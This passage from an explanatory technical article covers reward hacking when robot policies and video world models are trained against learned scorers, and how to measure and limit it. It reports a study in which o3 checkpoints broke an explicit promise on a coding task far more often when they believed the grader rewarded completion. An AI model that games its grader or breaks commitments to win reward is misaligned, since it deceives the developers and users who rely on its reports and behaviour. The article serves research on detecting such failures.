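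However, the correction relies on clips from demonstrations. A failing policy produces images unlike those in the demonstrations, and a world model may produce images that no camera could record. A developer who trains inside a world model would need to repeat the test on clips generated by that model.

Reward hacking can also begin earlier, when developers train the world model itself with reinforcement learning. The video generator is then the policy, and a scorer rewards its clips. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained world models against two general-purpose video scorers. The scores mostly fluctuated and the videos hardly improved, but some clips with obvious faults scored highly. In some, blur or shadow hid a physical defect. In others, almost nothing moved, the background was nearly empty, or objects broke the laws of physics while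 appearing to follow the instruction.

Li and colleagues also tested the scorers on 60 clips in which the robot failed or nobody could see the outcome. Both gave every clip a positive score. That is partly expected, since a scorer that grades visual quality would rarely give exactly zero, but it means either scorer can give a failed attempt a positive score.

Their replacement describes the clip before it receives the instruction, then checks the description and the frames against a list of requirements. A final rule sets the reward to zero if the task failed or the outcome can't be seen. With one of two underlying models, adding this rule cut wrongly rewarded clips from 48 to 0. Li and colleagues developed the system on the same clips, which were labeled automatically, so new clips would probably produce some errors. Training against the new reward raised accuracy on a robotics benchmark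 by 0.8 to 3.1 points across three world models.

Training a policy in a world model that was trained against a flawed scorer is especially risky, because the world model has learned to produce clips that the scorer overrates. If the policy's reward model also overrates those clips, the imagined visits F̂ concentrate where R̂ − R is large, and the first term of the formula grows. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures in systems that predict and score the future using shared data or representations.

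### Acting on a belief about the grader

Language models can also learn something about the process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then behave identically.

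Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the prompt had simply stated the preferences, a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

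The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after the documents about completion, so those documents didn't create the behaviour. The documents about honesty nearly removed it, which suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also leaned more towards arbitrary styles, such as double quotation marks, when the documents said the grader preferred them. When the documents contrasted users' preferences with developers' instead, the effect of those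 preferences changed comparatively little over training.

The experiment measures only whether behaviour follows a belief about the grader, so it does not show explicit planning. A learned habit of doing what the grader rewards would be enough to produce the result, without the model simulating consequences or comparing alternatives.

Even so, the result weakens a protection that model-free policies seemed to offer, which is that they must produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. A reward-seeking model may act on a flaw just from learning that it exists. In the coding evaluations, the checkpoints shifted towards a style because documents described it as rewarded, without earning any reward for it. Developers who watch a policy's samples for early exploits could therefore get less warning. A reward-seeking agent with a good world model could also search for actions that it predicts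 will satisfy the grader, though Højmark and colleagues didn't test such an agent.

### Which error to measure, and when to stop

Each measure in the robot systems corresponds to a remedy described earlier, and each leaves something exposed.

| Measure | Kind of remedy | What the policy can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rollouts near the point of failure (WoVR) | Short horizon | Errors of the success classifier |
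| Retraining the video model on the new policy's runs (WoVR) | Correction | Errors that no policy has reached yet |
| Separate rewards for each stage (WoVR+) | Short horizon | Stage detectors, and the handover between stages |
| Lower rewards for unreliable clips (HaWMPO) | Pessimism | Realistic clips that the reward model misreads |
| Steering a frozen policy (PlayWorld) | Closeness to known behaviour | Errors on familiar movements |

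Most of these measures deal with the dynamics. If the video model shows a cube stopping just short of the box, exactly as it would in reality, the clip is reliable and HaWMPO leaves its reward almost unchanged. If the classifier calls it a success, training reinforces the miss. Retraining has a similar limit, because recordings of the robot correct a video model without any labels, but they correct the classifier only if somebody also marks which runs succeeded. (An agent with a safety budget has a third learned model to check, since the planner favours plans whose cost the model underestimates.)

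A developer can find out which error is larger with three success rates, all for the policy that training has just produced:

1. the share of imagined runs that the classifier accepts
2. the share of the same runs in which a person sees success
3. the share of real runs that succeed

If success earns 1 and failure 0, the first rate minus the second is the reward term of the formula, and the second minus the third is the dynamics term. If the rates are 90%, 60% and 55%, the reward model accounts for 30 points of the optimism and the video model for 5, so better labels will help more than better video. If they are 90%, 85% and 55%, the reward model accounts for 5 points and the video model for 30, so better video will help more. The person should judge only whether the clip ends in success, even if a box teleports on the way, because impossible physics belongs to the dynamics term.

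Any comparison of predicted and real success has to use the optimized policy. PlayWorld's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with real ones across 18 policies, but those policies had learned from demonstrations, and none had trained inside the video model. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that predictions would be accurate for a policy that has exploited the model for thousands of steps.

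Deciding when to stop requires real trials too, and a small number of trials gives a noisy estimate of the success rate. Yin and colleagues ran 20 per checkpoint. At a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is then 11 percentage points, so a fall to 50% would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 400 trials of each checkpoint. A more practical approach is to plan a few stopping points in advance, run as many real trials as possible at each, and stop or retrain when imagined success has clearly risen and real success hasn't.
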